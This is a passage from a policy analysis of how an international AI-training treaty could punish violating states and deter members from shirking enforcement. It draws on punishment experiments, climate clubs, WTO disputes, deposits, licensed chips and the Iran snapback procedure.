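Fehr and Gächter's players never learned who had punished them, so they couldn't retaliate. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis 2004) added a stage in which players learned who had punished them and could pay to reduce the punisher's income. Groups with fixed members gave 8.4 tokens on average, compared with 3.5 when nobody could punish and 14.8 in control groups that could punish without facing retaliation. Players retaliated against 30 per cent of punishments in the fixed groups and 25 per cent in groups whose members were reshuffled. A later article, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis 2008), reports that groups earned less than when punishment was impossible.

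The threat of retaliation made players punish less often, although they had more free riding to punish. Punishment also had less effect. Only 30 per cent of punished players in the fixed groups gave more afterwards, compared with 89 per cent in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. In one group, three members gave all 20 tokens for most of the game while the fourth never gave more than 13. The three punished little, and from the seventh round they cut their own contributions sharply.

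A punisher with no stake in the dispute can also face revenge. *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (2014) reports a three-person game in which many people took revenge on an outsider who had punished them, and this threat made outsiders much less willing to punish. Selfish behaviour did not become more common, however, so the harm to cooperation may depend on the game.

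Nikiforakis thinks his experiment may understate the problem, because real free riders are often stronger than the people who might punish them. He adds that retaliation, unlike punishment, is not a public good. A violator that deters its punishers keeps the benefit for itself, so it has no reason to wait for others to retaliate.

### Axelrod's metanorms

Peer punishment could still work if members also punished shirkers. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated 20 players with two traits. Boldness is how much risk of being seen a player will accept to break a rule, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a violation it sees. When a player breaks the rule, it gains 3 points and every other player loses 1. When a player punishes a violation, the violator loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Players with higher scores leave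 more copies of themselves in the next generation, and their traits occasionally change at random. Because punishers lose points, vengefulness tends to decline, and bolder players then score higher. Some runs ended with most players breaking the rule.

Axelrod then added what he called a metanorm, which let players also punish anyone who saw a violation and did not punish it. A player that gave up 2 points to punish a violator now avoided a possible loss of 9, so vengefulness spread and the rule held. The same trait governed both kinds of punishment, so the model did not need ever higher levels of punishment to enforce the ones below. No player could punish violators but spare those who failed to punish them, whereas a state easily can.

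Later studies cast doubt on this result. Matthews (2015), in *Evolution of Norms*, rebuilt the simulation and found that metanorms produced high vengefulness quickly and predictably, but that widespread violation was rare even without them. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, obtained the opposite of Axelrod's results by running the model longer, slightly changing some parameters, or replacing arbitrary assumptions. According to *Axelrod's metanorms models*, the long-run outcome does not depend on where the players start, because random changes in their traits can eventually take the population from any state to any other. Axelrod's runs of 100 generations may have stopped at a stage the population would later have left.

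The simulated players also know about every violation and every punishment, which *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* calls an unreasonable expectation. Treaty members cannot apply a metanorm if they cannot see who is trading with the violator.

### Paying for punishment in advance

While everyone keeps the rule, a peer punisher has nobody to punish and cannot be told apart from a member who would not punish. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, explain that the number of punishers can then fall by chance, and the group finds out only when free riders return. A pool avoids this problem because anyone can see who has not contributed to it, even when nobody has broken the rule.

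Yamagishi's 1986 experiment was an early test of a pool. Members of 48 four-person groups in Japan could pay into a fund that fined whoever had contributed least to the public good, and they did pay. Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 North American groups and confirmed the main findings. The Americans were more trusting and cooperated more than the Japanese when there was no fund. He had also predicted a difference in payments to the fund, but did not find it.

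Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) let eight groups of five people use either form of punishment in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*. In each round, a player could sit out and receive €0.40, or join in and decide whether to put €0.50 into a pot that the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 and shared out. Before seeing what others gave, a player could pay €0.50 towards a police force, and each free rider then lost €1 for every player who had paid. After seeing the contributions, a player could also pay €0.50 to fine one free rider €1. Contributors who left punishment to others were not fined in the first ten rounds, but faced the same fines as free riders in the next 15.

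At first, players used both peer punishment and the police sparingly, though they used the police slightly more. Once players who didn't pay for the police were fined, peer punishment almost disappeared. In 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds, most of the group paid for the police. If the other four players paid, anyone who didn't saved €0.50 but was fined €4.

This stability was expensive. When all five players contributed and paid for the police, they earned €0.55 each, compared with the €1.05 they could have earned by contributing without any police. In other groups, where the police was the only form of punishment, income fell by about a third once shirkers faced fines. Traulsen and colleagues took the high cost of the police from a theoretical model, and they note that a cheaper police would have wasted less. The cost also affects whether people pay voluntarily. Kamei, Putterman and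 Tyran, in *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, found that people keep doing the work needed to sustain a sanction scheme when that work costs little relative to the public good.

### How a punishment fund runs out of money

Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, simulated a large population on a grid, in which players tend to copy more successful neighbours. Some contribute to the public good and also pay β into a punishment fund. Violators do neither and pay a fine of γ. Shirkers contribute but don't pay into the fund, and their fine is δγ, where δ is at most 1. Since those who pay and those who shirk are otherwise equally well off, paying is the better choice when

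δγ > β.

With β at 1 and shirkers fined half as much as violators, the threshold fine is γ = 2. At a fine of 1.99, the shirkers drove out the players who paid into the fund, and at 2.01, the players who paid drove out the shirkers. The fund could cover its costs only once the shirkers had gone. It could then stay solvent with up to half the population violating the rule, if the fines and the gains from cooperation were large enough. A treaty body might therefore survive many violations but fail if its members can stop paying without consequence.

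The condition means little more than that members pay their dues when not paying costs more. The difficulty for a real institution is collecting any fines from a member that refuses to pay, whereas in Perc's model every player pays.

### When shirkers help

Some simulations suggest that a group can benefit when some of its members don't punish. In the model of Chen and colleagues, a random draw in each round decides which contributors must punish, and those chosen split the full cost of the fines. When all contributors had to punish in every round, the cost ruined those who lived next to many violators, and the violators took over. When half of them punished at a time, the violators disappeared. The contributors who weren't punishing kept their incomes high enough for others to copy them, while nearby punishers held the violators' incomes down. Taking turns in a fixed order also worked. But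 when the same players never punished, they became separated from the punishers, and the violators defeated each group separately.

Treaty members could take turns doing work that any of them can do, such as supplying inspectors. But they could not take turns closing a chokepoint that only one state holds. A violator might also time its breach for a year when weak members were on duty.

Violators can also be weakened when some of them leave punishing to others. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017) models a game in which violators can give up some of their own payoff to punish contributors. Violators who left this to others kept more of their payoff. They formed a layer around the contributors who punished and shielded them from the hostile violators, and the punishing contributors eventually took over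 the population. This happened only when punishing reduced the punisher's payoff by a fairly large amount and players dealt with a few fixed neighbours. Still, a treaty violator's allies would each rather leave retaliation against the punishers to the others, even if the violator itself has strong reason to retaliate.

### From laboratory groups to states

The laboratory groups had four or five members, which is about the number of states that could seriously harm a foreign AI developer. The simulations are less like international politics, because a state that does badly is not replaced by a copy of a richer neighbour. They are more useful for showing which choice does better than for predicting what a few governments would do.

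The players were also equals, in that each paid the same amount to hurt any other. A large state can do far more damage to D than D can do to it, and it may have an army, so retaliation would probably deter D more than it deterred the students. The effect of anonymity is harder to judge. The experimenters hid identities to prevent reputations from forming, but governments know who punished them and remember it for decades. This makes grudges more dangerous, though it also gives a state a reason to be known for doing its share.

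Most of the subjects could not leave the game, but those in the police experiment could sit out a round for €0.40. They would have done better to sit out if the police had cost more than €0.65. A state can likewise withdraw from a treaty if enforcement costs too much, and it is then no longer subject to fines for shirking.

The largest difference between the laboratory and a treaty is who collects the money. In the laboratory, the experimenters deducted every tax and fine, and no player could refuse. A treaty body cannot force a government to pay unless it already holds something that belongs to that government.

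### Dividing the work in a treaty

A common body with its own budget could inspect data centres and certify which members had kept the limit on training and which had done their share of the punishing. It could also hold deposits large enough to cover the compensation that would deter shirking in the example. These would be slightly more than 8 units each for D and E and about half that for B and C. The body could then keep a shirker's money without its cooperation, much as the experimenters did. Members would have to trust the body not to accuse the wrong state, which is a good reason to pay for careful inspection first.

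Only members can close their markets to a violator or stop exports to it, because governments control customs and export licences. No plausible budget would let the common body buy a substitute for Taiwan's chip factories. The violator would retaliate against the states that took these steps, even if the common body had asked them to. A common body therefore leaves the most expensive part of punishment to its members, although a member that ignored the body's request would lose its deposit.

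How much to spend on the body depends partly on how often members expect breaches. In the example, joint punishment costs the five states 30 units, or 3 a year on average if a breach occurs once a decade. A standing body that cost more than 3 units a year would be a poor replacement for punishment by members, even if it punished equally well. Inspection, however, has to continue in years without a breach, or nobody will notice when one occurs. That favours a small body that spends most of its money on finding evidence.

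The body also needs protection from its largest contributors. If members paid in proportion to their stakes, A would supply 40 per cent of the budget and could withhold that share if it broke the treaty. A reserve that all members had paid into beforehand would let the inspectors keep working while the other members decided what to do.

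## Choosing penalties that cost the punishers little

In the invented example, four of the five treaty members leave punishment to A because punishing costs each of them 6 units and returns only 4 or 2. Suppose a different penalty worked equally well but cost each punisher 1.5. Even D and E, which each gain 2 from their own punishment, would then punish without being asked, and no one would need to watch for shirkers. The group would be 92.5 units better off than if nobody punished, compared with 70 when each punishment costs 6.

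A cheap penalty is no bargain if it achieves little. Let c be what punishing costs a state, e the amount by which it raises the probability that the violator stops, and v the value that the state places on stopping it. The state punishes unasked when

c/e < v.

With a cost of 6 and an effect of 0.2, the ratio of cost to effect is 30, and only A's stake of 40 exceeds it. If the cost is 1.5 and the effect is still 0.2, the ratio is 7.5, which is below every member's stake. A diplomatic protest that costs 0.3 but raises the probability by only 0.005 has a ratio of 60, so even A would not make one.

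The table ranks some possible penalties by the burden they place on the punishers, lightest first. The entries are rough judgements, because states have not yet tried most of these penalties on an AI developer.

| Penalty | Cost to the punishers | Harm to the violator | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping its deposit | None | The size of the deposit | Days |
| Excluding it from shared computing | Little, if others want the capacity | Small if it has its own data centres | Days |
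| Not renewing its chip licences | Little at the time | Very large if its chips need them | Days or weeks |
| A small tariff on all its exports | Large importers may gain | Moderate | Months |
| Barring its AI services | Users pay more, rival firms gain | Lost foreign revenue | Weeks |
| Refusing chips and servicing | Suppliers lose sales | Large, but it builds up over time | Months or years |
| Ending most trade | Large | Large | Months or years |

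### Montreal's ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 bans trade in ozone-depleting substances between its parties and countries outside it. Barrett thinks the threat of this ban was credible mainly because of leakage, which occurs when some countries cut their production of a harmful substance and factories elsewhere make more of it. Without the ban on imports, a member that closed its own factories would have lost the industry to outsiders and done little for the ozone layer.

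The protocol now has 198 parties, so the ban no longer applies to any country. It is unclear how much the ban contributed to this, because poorer members were also paid to join. Barrett adds that the payments made the threat fairer, since some countries had damaged the ozone layer without having much interest in protecting it. The protocol set no penalty for members that broke it. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members hinted that they would restrict trade with it, and Barrett says the hint was enough.

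The ban also cost the protocol's members little because it covered few goods. Members also threatened to restrict products made with the banned substances, but by 1999 they had not needed to do so. A similar ban for climate change would have to cover nearly all goods, since making almost any product releases greenhouse gases.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposes a simpler penalty for countries that stay out of a climate agreement. Club members agree on a minimum price for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff does not depend on how much carbon went into each product, because its purpose is to make countries join.

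A small tariff can benefit the country that levies it. Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, explain that it reduces demand for the import, so foreign sellers lower their prices, but that it also prevents some worthwhile trade. In the simplest case the gain grows in proportion to the tariff rate t and the loss in proportion to its square, so the importer's net gain is

at − bt²,

where a and b depend on the market. This is largest at t = a/2b and becomes a loss above a/b. A small country has almost no influence on world prices, so its a is close to zero and it gains next to nothing.

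Nordhaus tested the club in a model of 15 regions. The table shows what the United States would gain or lose each year, in billions of dollars, if the carbon price were $25 and all other high-income countries had joined.

| Tariff on non-members | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| 4 per cent | 35.5 | −8.6 |

With the tariff, the United States would gain $44.1 billion by joining, whereas without it the country would gain $8.2 billion by staying out. Most of the benefit of joining comes from the tariffs that the United States would levy on the remaining outsiders. The gain from those tariffs disappears once every country has joined, but any country that then left would face tariffs from all the others.

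Without a tariff, no region joins in any of the simulations. With a carbon price of $25 or less, a tariff of 2 per cent or more brings in every region. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff secures over 90 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff does not bring in every region, because cutting emissions costs so much that most would rather pay the tariff. The tariff also costs outsiders less when few members levy it. A limit on AI training that blocked a very valuable model would resemble the $100 case. Nordhaus also says his model leaves out thresholds beyond which damage becomes catastrophic, and many supporters of an AI treaty fear such thresholds most.

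The main criticism is that outsiders may retaliate. Nordhaus assumes that countries will amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid outsiders to retaliate. When Hagen and Schneider allowed retaliation, the tariffs made large clubs more stable but weakened small ones, whose few members face tariffs from most of the world. With retaliation, having no club at all is always stable. In most of their scenarios, the smallest club that can survive with tariffs and retaliation is much larger than the one that is stable without sanctions. *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, a summary of their later published study, concludes that the sanctions cannot succeed unless both Europe and the United States are members of the club.

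Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, also allow retaliation but reach a more hopeful result. In their model, if the European Union and the United States found the club, every country joins at carbon prices up to $53, and global emissions fall by 18.6 per cent. If China is also a founder, the maximum price rises to $89, and emissions fall by 28 per cent. This is compatible with the threshold Hagen and Schneider found, because the model assumes that a powerful group of founders has already committed.

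*A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes applying such tariffs to members that break the rules as well as to non-members, with reductions for developing countries with low emissions but none for the largest emitters. The tariffs would probably achieve little if a country as large as the United States broke an AI treaty. Hagen and Schneider cite a model by Böhringer and Rutherford in which even a trade war is not a credible way to force the United States back into the Paris climate agreement, because the country has too much power in world markets.

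### Antigua's award against the United States

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules already let a state restrict trade with a violator, but only if it brought the complaint and won. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda complained that the United States was shutting its online gambling firms out of the American market. Antigua won, partly because the United States allowed online betting on horse races. Antigua put its losses at $3.44 billion a year and the United States put them at $500,000, according to the Taipei Times (2007). In December 2007 the arbitrator settled on $21 million, less than 1 per cent of Antigua's figure.

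The dispute was over services, so Antigua would normally have retaliated against American services. But it could restrict few of them without harming itself, as the news service IP-Watch (2013) explains. The arbitrator instead let it suspend American intellectual property rights, up to a value of $21 million a year, so that it could, for example, copy films and music without permission. Copying a film costs very little, but Wohl, a trade analyst at the US International Trade Commission, warns that such a suspension may be difficult and costly to carry out.

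Antigua did not ask for final authorisation to retaliate until January 2013, and a year later it was still threatening retaliation without carrying it out (IP-Watch, 2014). By 2017 it estimated its accumulated losses at more than $200 million. It had rejected an American offer of about $2 million and still called retaliation an option (IP-Watch, 2017). The United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026, according to *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (Wilkinson, 2026).

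Six other WTO members, including China, Japan and the European Communities, joined the case as third parties (US Trade Representative, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*). None of them could retaliate on Antigua's behalf. A rule like this gives every other state a legal excuse to leave punishment to the complainant. It also ties the penalty to the complainant's own loss, which for a small state may be far too little to stop the violator. In the invented example, if only D could punish, it would not, because it would spend 6 to gain 2.

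A powerful state can also obstruct the court. On 25 September 2026, the United States blocked the selection of judges for the WTO's appeals body for the 100th time (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

### Selling the right to retaliate

In 2002 Mexico proposed letting a state in Antigua's position sell its right to retaliate. The state could sell to a larger country whose tariffs would hurt the violator, and would at least receive some money. Bagwell, Mavroidis and Staiger (2003), in *The Case for Auctioning Countermeasures in the WTO*, modelled such a sale as an auction. In their model, the right is always retired if the violator can bid, but if the violator is excluded there may be no bids at all, even though other countries would value the right.

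Suppose that in the example D holds the only right to punish, and any buyer who used it would lose 3 units instead of 6. If A bought the right for almost nothing and used it, A would gain 5 units overall, and B would gain 1 by doing the same. But A would gain 8 if B punished instead, and B would gain 4 if A did. If each waits for the other to buy the right, D receives no bids, so the sale moves second-order free riding into the auction without removing it.

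In a trade dispute, letting the violator buy back the right can be reasonable, because the injured state gets compensation. In an AI treaty, it would mean selling permission for the breach, with D keeping the money while the other members bore the risk. An AI treaty that used tradable rights would have to bar the violator from bidding. It would then need another remedy for auctions that drew no bids, such as letting several members share the right and its cost.

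### Chips, computing and market access

Refusing to sell chips does the most damage to a violator that cannot make its own, but it also costs the punishers more than most other penalties aimed at AI. Chip designers, factories and equipment makers lose sales, and their governments lose tax revenue. The violator can use its existing stock, smuggle chips or pay domestic firms to make replacements, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals or components. Refusing to service chipmaking equipment works faster than refusing to sell new machines, because chip factories need the manufacturers' engineers and spare parts to keep running.

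The other members can share the supplier's loss. In the earlier case, D would lose 12 units by closing an indispensable stage and gain only 10, so the others could make it willing to act by paying it slightly more than 2. A chipmaking state might abuse the penalty by accusing a foreign competitor to help its own industry. The treaty could guard against this by requiring an inspector's finding before any refusal to supply and ending the refusal once inspectors confirm that the breach has stopped.

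Excluding a violator from shared computing is cheaper. MIRI proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, and the other members could later withdraw a violator's access. The clusters' owners would lose the violator's fees but would soon recover the money if other users were waiting for the capacity. A state that can train a frontier model has its own data centres, so exclusion would hardly affect it. The penalty would work better against a shirker such as D, whose researchers might have no other access to advanced chips. A violator that hosts some of the clusters could shut the others out in return, so members should spread the clusters over several countries. Host states could also withdraw access over an unrelated quarrel, so members should decide jointly when to exclude a user.

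Barring a violator's AI services works much as the Montreal ban did. MIRI suggests import bans on non-members' AI services, which might otherwise undercut firms that pay to comply with safety rules. The violator's firms would lose foreign customers, and users in the member states would lose products they like, but the members' own AI companies would gain business. Those companies would then lobby for the ban, making it easier to start but harder to end. Giving the ban a fixed expiry date, and allowing renewal only after a new inspection, would limit this protectionism.

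The violator could still sell through resellers in other countries, or release a model's files for anyone to run. It could also bar the members' services in return. If the violator has a right under trade law to sell its services in the members' markets, the ban could put the punishers in the position of the United States in the Antigua case. The ban would then need an exception in trade law, as Nordhaus's tariffs would.

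### Deposits

A deposit is money or other property that a state hands over when it joins and loses if it breaks the treaty or shirks. It replaces the years of exclusion needed to deter shirking in the earlier calculations. Let c be the cost of punishing, g the state's own gain from its punishment, and p the probability that the others notice if it shirks. The deposit has to be larger than

(c − g)/p.

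If the others notice shirking half the time, this gives the same amounts as before, 8 for D and E and 4 for B and C, and A needs no deposit. Unlike the length of an exclusion, these amounts do not depend on how much a state values the future, because the members already hold the money.

Penalties that cost the punishers less also require smaller deposits. If punishing costs 6 units, the five members have to deposit 24 in total. If it costs 3, B and C will punish voluntarily, and D and E need to deposit only 2 each. If it costs 1.5, nobody needs a deposit against shirking.

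Each state should earn interest on its deposit. Without interest, a deposit of 8 would cost D 0.4 a year at 5 per cent, or 4 over a decade. If breaches happened once a decade, D would gain only 2 from joint punishment compared with leaving A to punish alone. That is less than the lost interest, so D would rather stay out of the scheme.

A deposit against breaking the treaty itself would have to be far larger. It would need to exceed 70 units to deter a breach that is worth 35 and that the others detect half the time. A government that expected a decisive military or economic lead would accept that loss. The punishers lose no revenue by keeping the money, but the violator might seize property they hold in its territory. It might also try to withdraw its deposit before the others can keep it, so the notice period for withdrawal should be longer than a training run.

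Deposits are easy to abuse if the accusers share the money. It would be safer to spend forfeited deposits on inspection and to require, before any forfeiture, a finding from inspectors who gain nothing from the result. If an honest D risked losing its deposit by error in one breach out of 20, the deposit would have to rise from 8 to about 8.9, because honesty would no longer protect D fully. Several banks in different countries could hold the money so that no single government could seize it all.

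### Chips that need a licence

Chipmakers could build AI chips that stop working unless treaty members regularly renew a licence. Each chip would contain a counter that runs down, and only a digitally signed message could reset it. If the licence lasted a week, a violator could lose its computing power before it finished a training run of several months. Few other penalties act quickly enough to keep a violator from getting the model.

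This arrangement also makes shirking easier to detect. A state that wants to avoid imposing ordinary sanctions can keep trading with the violator and hope that nobody notices. Here, states punish the violator by not signing the renewal, so a state that wants to help the violator has to sign, and the other members can see that it did.

The members have to choose how many signatures a renewal needs. Suppose the five members other than the chips' owner each hold a key. Each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing to sign after a real breach and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing when there has been none. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

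| Signatures needed, out of five | Chance that a violator's chips stop | Chance that an honest state's chips stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 73.7% | Almost none |
| 1 | 32.8% | Almost none |

Suppose a state needs signatures from some of five members to keep its chips running. If all five must sign, any one of them can stop a violator, but can also blackmail an honest state by threatening to refuse. If one signature is enough, a single friend can keep a violator's chips running. Requiring three or four signatures largely avoids both dangers. The numbers are invented, and real governments would not decide independently, since allies tend to make the same mistakes and protect the same friends.

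A government loses almost nothing by refusing to sign, but chipmakers may lose customers who don't want foreign governments to be able to switch off their computers. A refusal also takes revenue from the owners of the violator's data centres and from businesses abroad that rent computing from them. The violator could keep using chips sold before the licences began, or try to remove the lock from newer ones. If it makes its own chips, it could leave the lock out. The violator also holds a key, so if renewals required every signature, it could retaliate by refusing to sign, which would stop everyone else's chips.

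To prevent abuse, the treaty could allow a refusal only after inspectors had published a finding and the owner had been given a few days to answer it. But every extra day would give a real violator more time to train. The signing keys would need strong protection, because anyone who stole enough of them could keep a violator's chips running. The states with the most chips would be the hardest to persuade, because three foreign governments could shut down their AI industries under a rule requiring three signatures, and two could do so under a rule requiring four.

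## Deciding who declares a violation and how punishment begins

Before treaty members can keep a violator's deposit or let its chip licences lapse, somebody has to establish that a breach happened. A reluctant member's best excuse for not punishing is to dispute that the breach has been proven. A government that refuses to share the burden of punishing the violator is plainly shirking, but one that calls the evidence too weak may be sincere, and the other members often can't tell whether it is.

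Such excuses weaken every threat against shirkers. In the invented example, members notice half of all shirking, so D's deposit must exceed 8 units to make it punish. If members excuse half of the shirkers they notice because the evidence against the violator was doubtful, D would lose its deposit only a quarter of the times it shirked, and the deposit would have to exceed 16 units.

Doubt also stops members that would otherwise punish willingly. Member A gains 8 units by punishing a real violator and nothing by punishing an innocent state, and it loses 6 units either way. It should therefore punish only if it is more than 75 per cent sure of the breach.

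### Who finds the facts and who rules on them

A treaty has to specify who collects the evidence, who decides whether it proves a breach, how many votes that decision requires and how long it may take. It also has to specify whether penalties require a vote or begin unless a vote stops them. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied how several security agreements handle such questions, looking for lessons for AI. The table covers three of their cases and the Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear programme.

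| Agreement | Who finds the facts | Who rules on them | What can block a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The agency's 35-member board, then the UN Security Council | A veto by one of the Council's five permanent members |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Its 41-member council and the conference of all members | Too few votes |
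| New START, on American and Russian nuclear arms | Each side, by inspection and satellite | A joint commission, by consensus | Either side, including the accused |
| Resolution 2231, on Iran | IAEA | Any one participant in the nuclear deal can declare a breach | A Council resolution that no permanent member vetoes |

Consensus is the weakest of these rules, because the accused state can block a decision. When Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022, the treaty's joint commission had not met since the previous October. The IAEA's board can rule against a state over its objection, but it can only refer the case to the Security Council.

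Dai observes that states can save money by relying on the victims of a breach, who have their own reasons to report it, instead of having a treaty body search for breaches. An exporter, for example, soon notices an illegal tariff. But a secret training run may have no victims until the model is in use, so an AI treaty would need regular inspections. It should also accept tips from outsiders, since an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002.

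### Iran and the reversed veto

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. If Iran broke the limits, an ordinary resolution to restore the sanctions would need nine of the Security Council's 15 votes, and Russia or China could veto it. Resolution 2231 avoided this with a procedure called snapback, which Sievers and Daws (2020) describe in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*.

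A participant in the deal first takes its complaint to a joint commission, which has 15 days to settle it unless the participants agree to extend the time. If the complaint remains unsettled after this and any further steps, the participant can notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council must then vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must. Unless the resolution passes, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day.

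One permanent member can therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution that would keep them lifted. That resolution needs nine votes to pass, so a government that wants Iran punished but doesn't want to anger it can abstain. Abstaining usually makes sanctions harder to impose, but here it helps restore them.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 but tried in August 2020 to trigger snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. In a legal paper circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that it could still start the procedure because the Security Council resolution named it as a participant, and leaving the deal did not change this. European governments disagreed, and the attempt did not bring back the sanctions.

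France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025. There was little doubt about the facts. According to the Secretary-General's report *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (United Nations, 2025), the IAEA had verified that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent, and that it had exceeded the permitted stockpile nearly 50 times over. The three governments' power to trigger snapback was due to expire in October. Davenport (2025) reports in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* that they had offered to extend it if Iran became more open about its programme, but the two sides could not agree.

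The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted. Nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September. If the Council had instead voted on whether to restore the sanctions, the nine opponents would have had just enough votes to pass the resolution, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

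Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions had returned. They and Iran argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025. Russia added that the participants had never agreed to begin the complaint procedure. The Europeans replied that they had begun it in January 2020 and had followed the resolution exactly. A state that does not want to punish can challenge the procedure when the facts are hard to deny, and the arguments against snapback did not depend on how much uranium Iran had enriched.

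### What the restored sanctions changed

Many governments did act. On 29 September the European Union reimposed every measure against Iran that it had lifted in 2016, according to the law firm Debevoise's *United Nations, European Union and United Kingdom Reimposed Sanctions on Iran* (2025). The United Kingdom restored 121 listings of people and organisations, according to the UK government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (2025). Both wanted sanctions anyway, so Turkey's response is better evidence that the legal duty mattered. Turkey had not asked for the sanctions, but in October it froze the assets of people and organisations linked to Iran's nuclear programme, according to WorldECR's *Turkey freezes assets of Iranian individuals and entities under UN sanctions framework* (2025).

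Russia and China, the states whose cooperation mattered most, did not join in punishing Iran. The restored UN resolutions ban arms sales to Iran, but the United States says Russia sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). China buys most of Iran's oil exports. The resolutions do not forbid those purchases, so even full compliance would have left Iran its largest source of foreign income.

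The reversed vote also covered only the penalties. Russia and China could still block the choice of a chair for the Council's Iran sanctions committee, the appointment of members to its panel of experts, and the panel's yearly renewal. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026), the committee still had no chair in September 2026, and the two states had rejected all eight experts proposed for the panel. On 17 September they vetoed the panel's renewal, although 11 members voted for it. The dispute also delayed the choice of chairs for the Council's other committees, as Pakistan's delegate complains in the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

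Snapback gave the Europeans a legal claim on every UN member, but most of the punishment came from states that already favoured it. A treaty that copies the procedure should also let the inspectors' mandate, budget and appointments continue unless members vote to end them. Members should also expect the violator to retaliate against the inspectors. Iran moved to suspend a new agreement with the IAEA once the sanctions returned (*Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, Arms Control Today, 2025). The agency had already lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

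### North Korea's sanctions without their inspectors

UN sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so they continue without a vote. The panel of experts that reported on breaches needed yearly renewal, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, which ended 14 years of UN monitoring. Russia was thus able to close a panel that could have exposed it. The United Kingdom accuses Russia of having used North Korean missiles in Ukraine in breach of the sanctions.

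In October 2024, 11 states including the United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the UN panel's work outside the UN. Russia cannot veto this team, and its first report, in May 2025, described arms transfers between Russia and North Korea. But an unwilling government can dismiss its findings more easily, because the team consists of the United States and its allies, while the UN panel included Russian and Chinese experts. A similar team for Iran is possible, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

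The shirking began long before the panel was lost, so that loss does not explain most of it. RUSI's *Snapback*, an analysis from a British defence institute, calls compliance with the UN sanctions on both countries "spotty, even at the best of times". Russian and Chinese firms and banks helped North Korea evade the sanctions for years while the panel was still reporting. A permanent rule and accepted evidence preserved the legal claim but did not make Russia or China act on it.

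### The vote to suspend Syria

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention bypassed the Security Council to assign blame for chemical attacks. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for such attacks. The next year the convention's members voted to let the OPCW name those responsible by itself. In April 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved, but Syria did not.

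On 21 April 2021 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation. The decision needed two thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. If abstentions had counted as votes against, support would have been 87 out of 136, or 64 per cent, and Syria would have kept its rights. Because many governments would rather not take sides, a treaty's rule on abstentions can determine whether a punishment begins.

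Unlike snapback, this procedure needed a vote in favour, yet the penalty took full effect. The OPCW only had to stop counting Syria's votes, so no member had to give up trade and none could shirk. But the penalty was small and came four years after the attack. It did not persuade Bashar al-Assad's government, which fell in December 2024, to account fully for its chemical weapons.

### What inspectors could see of a training run

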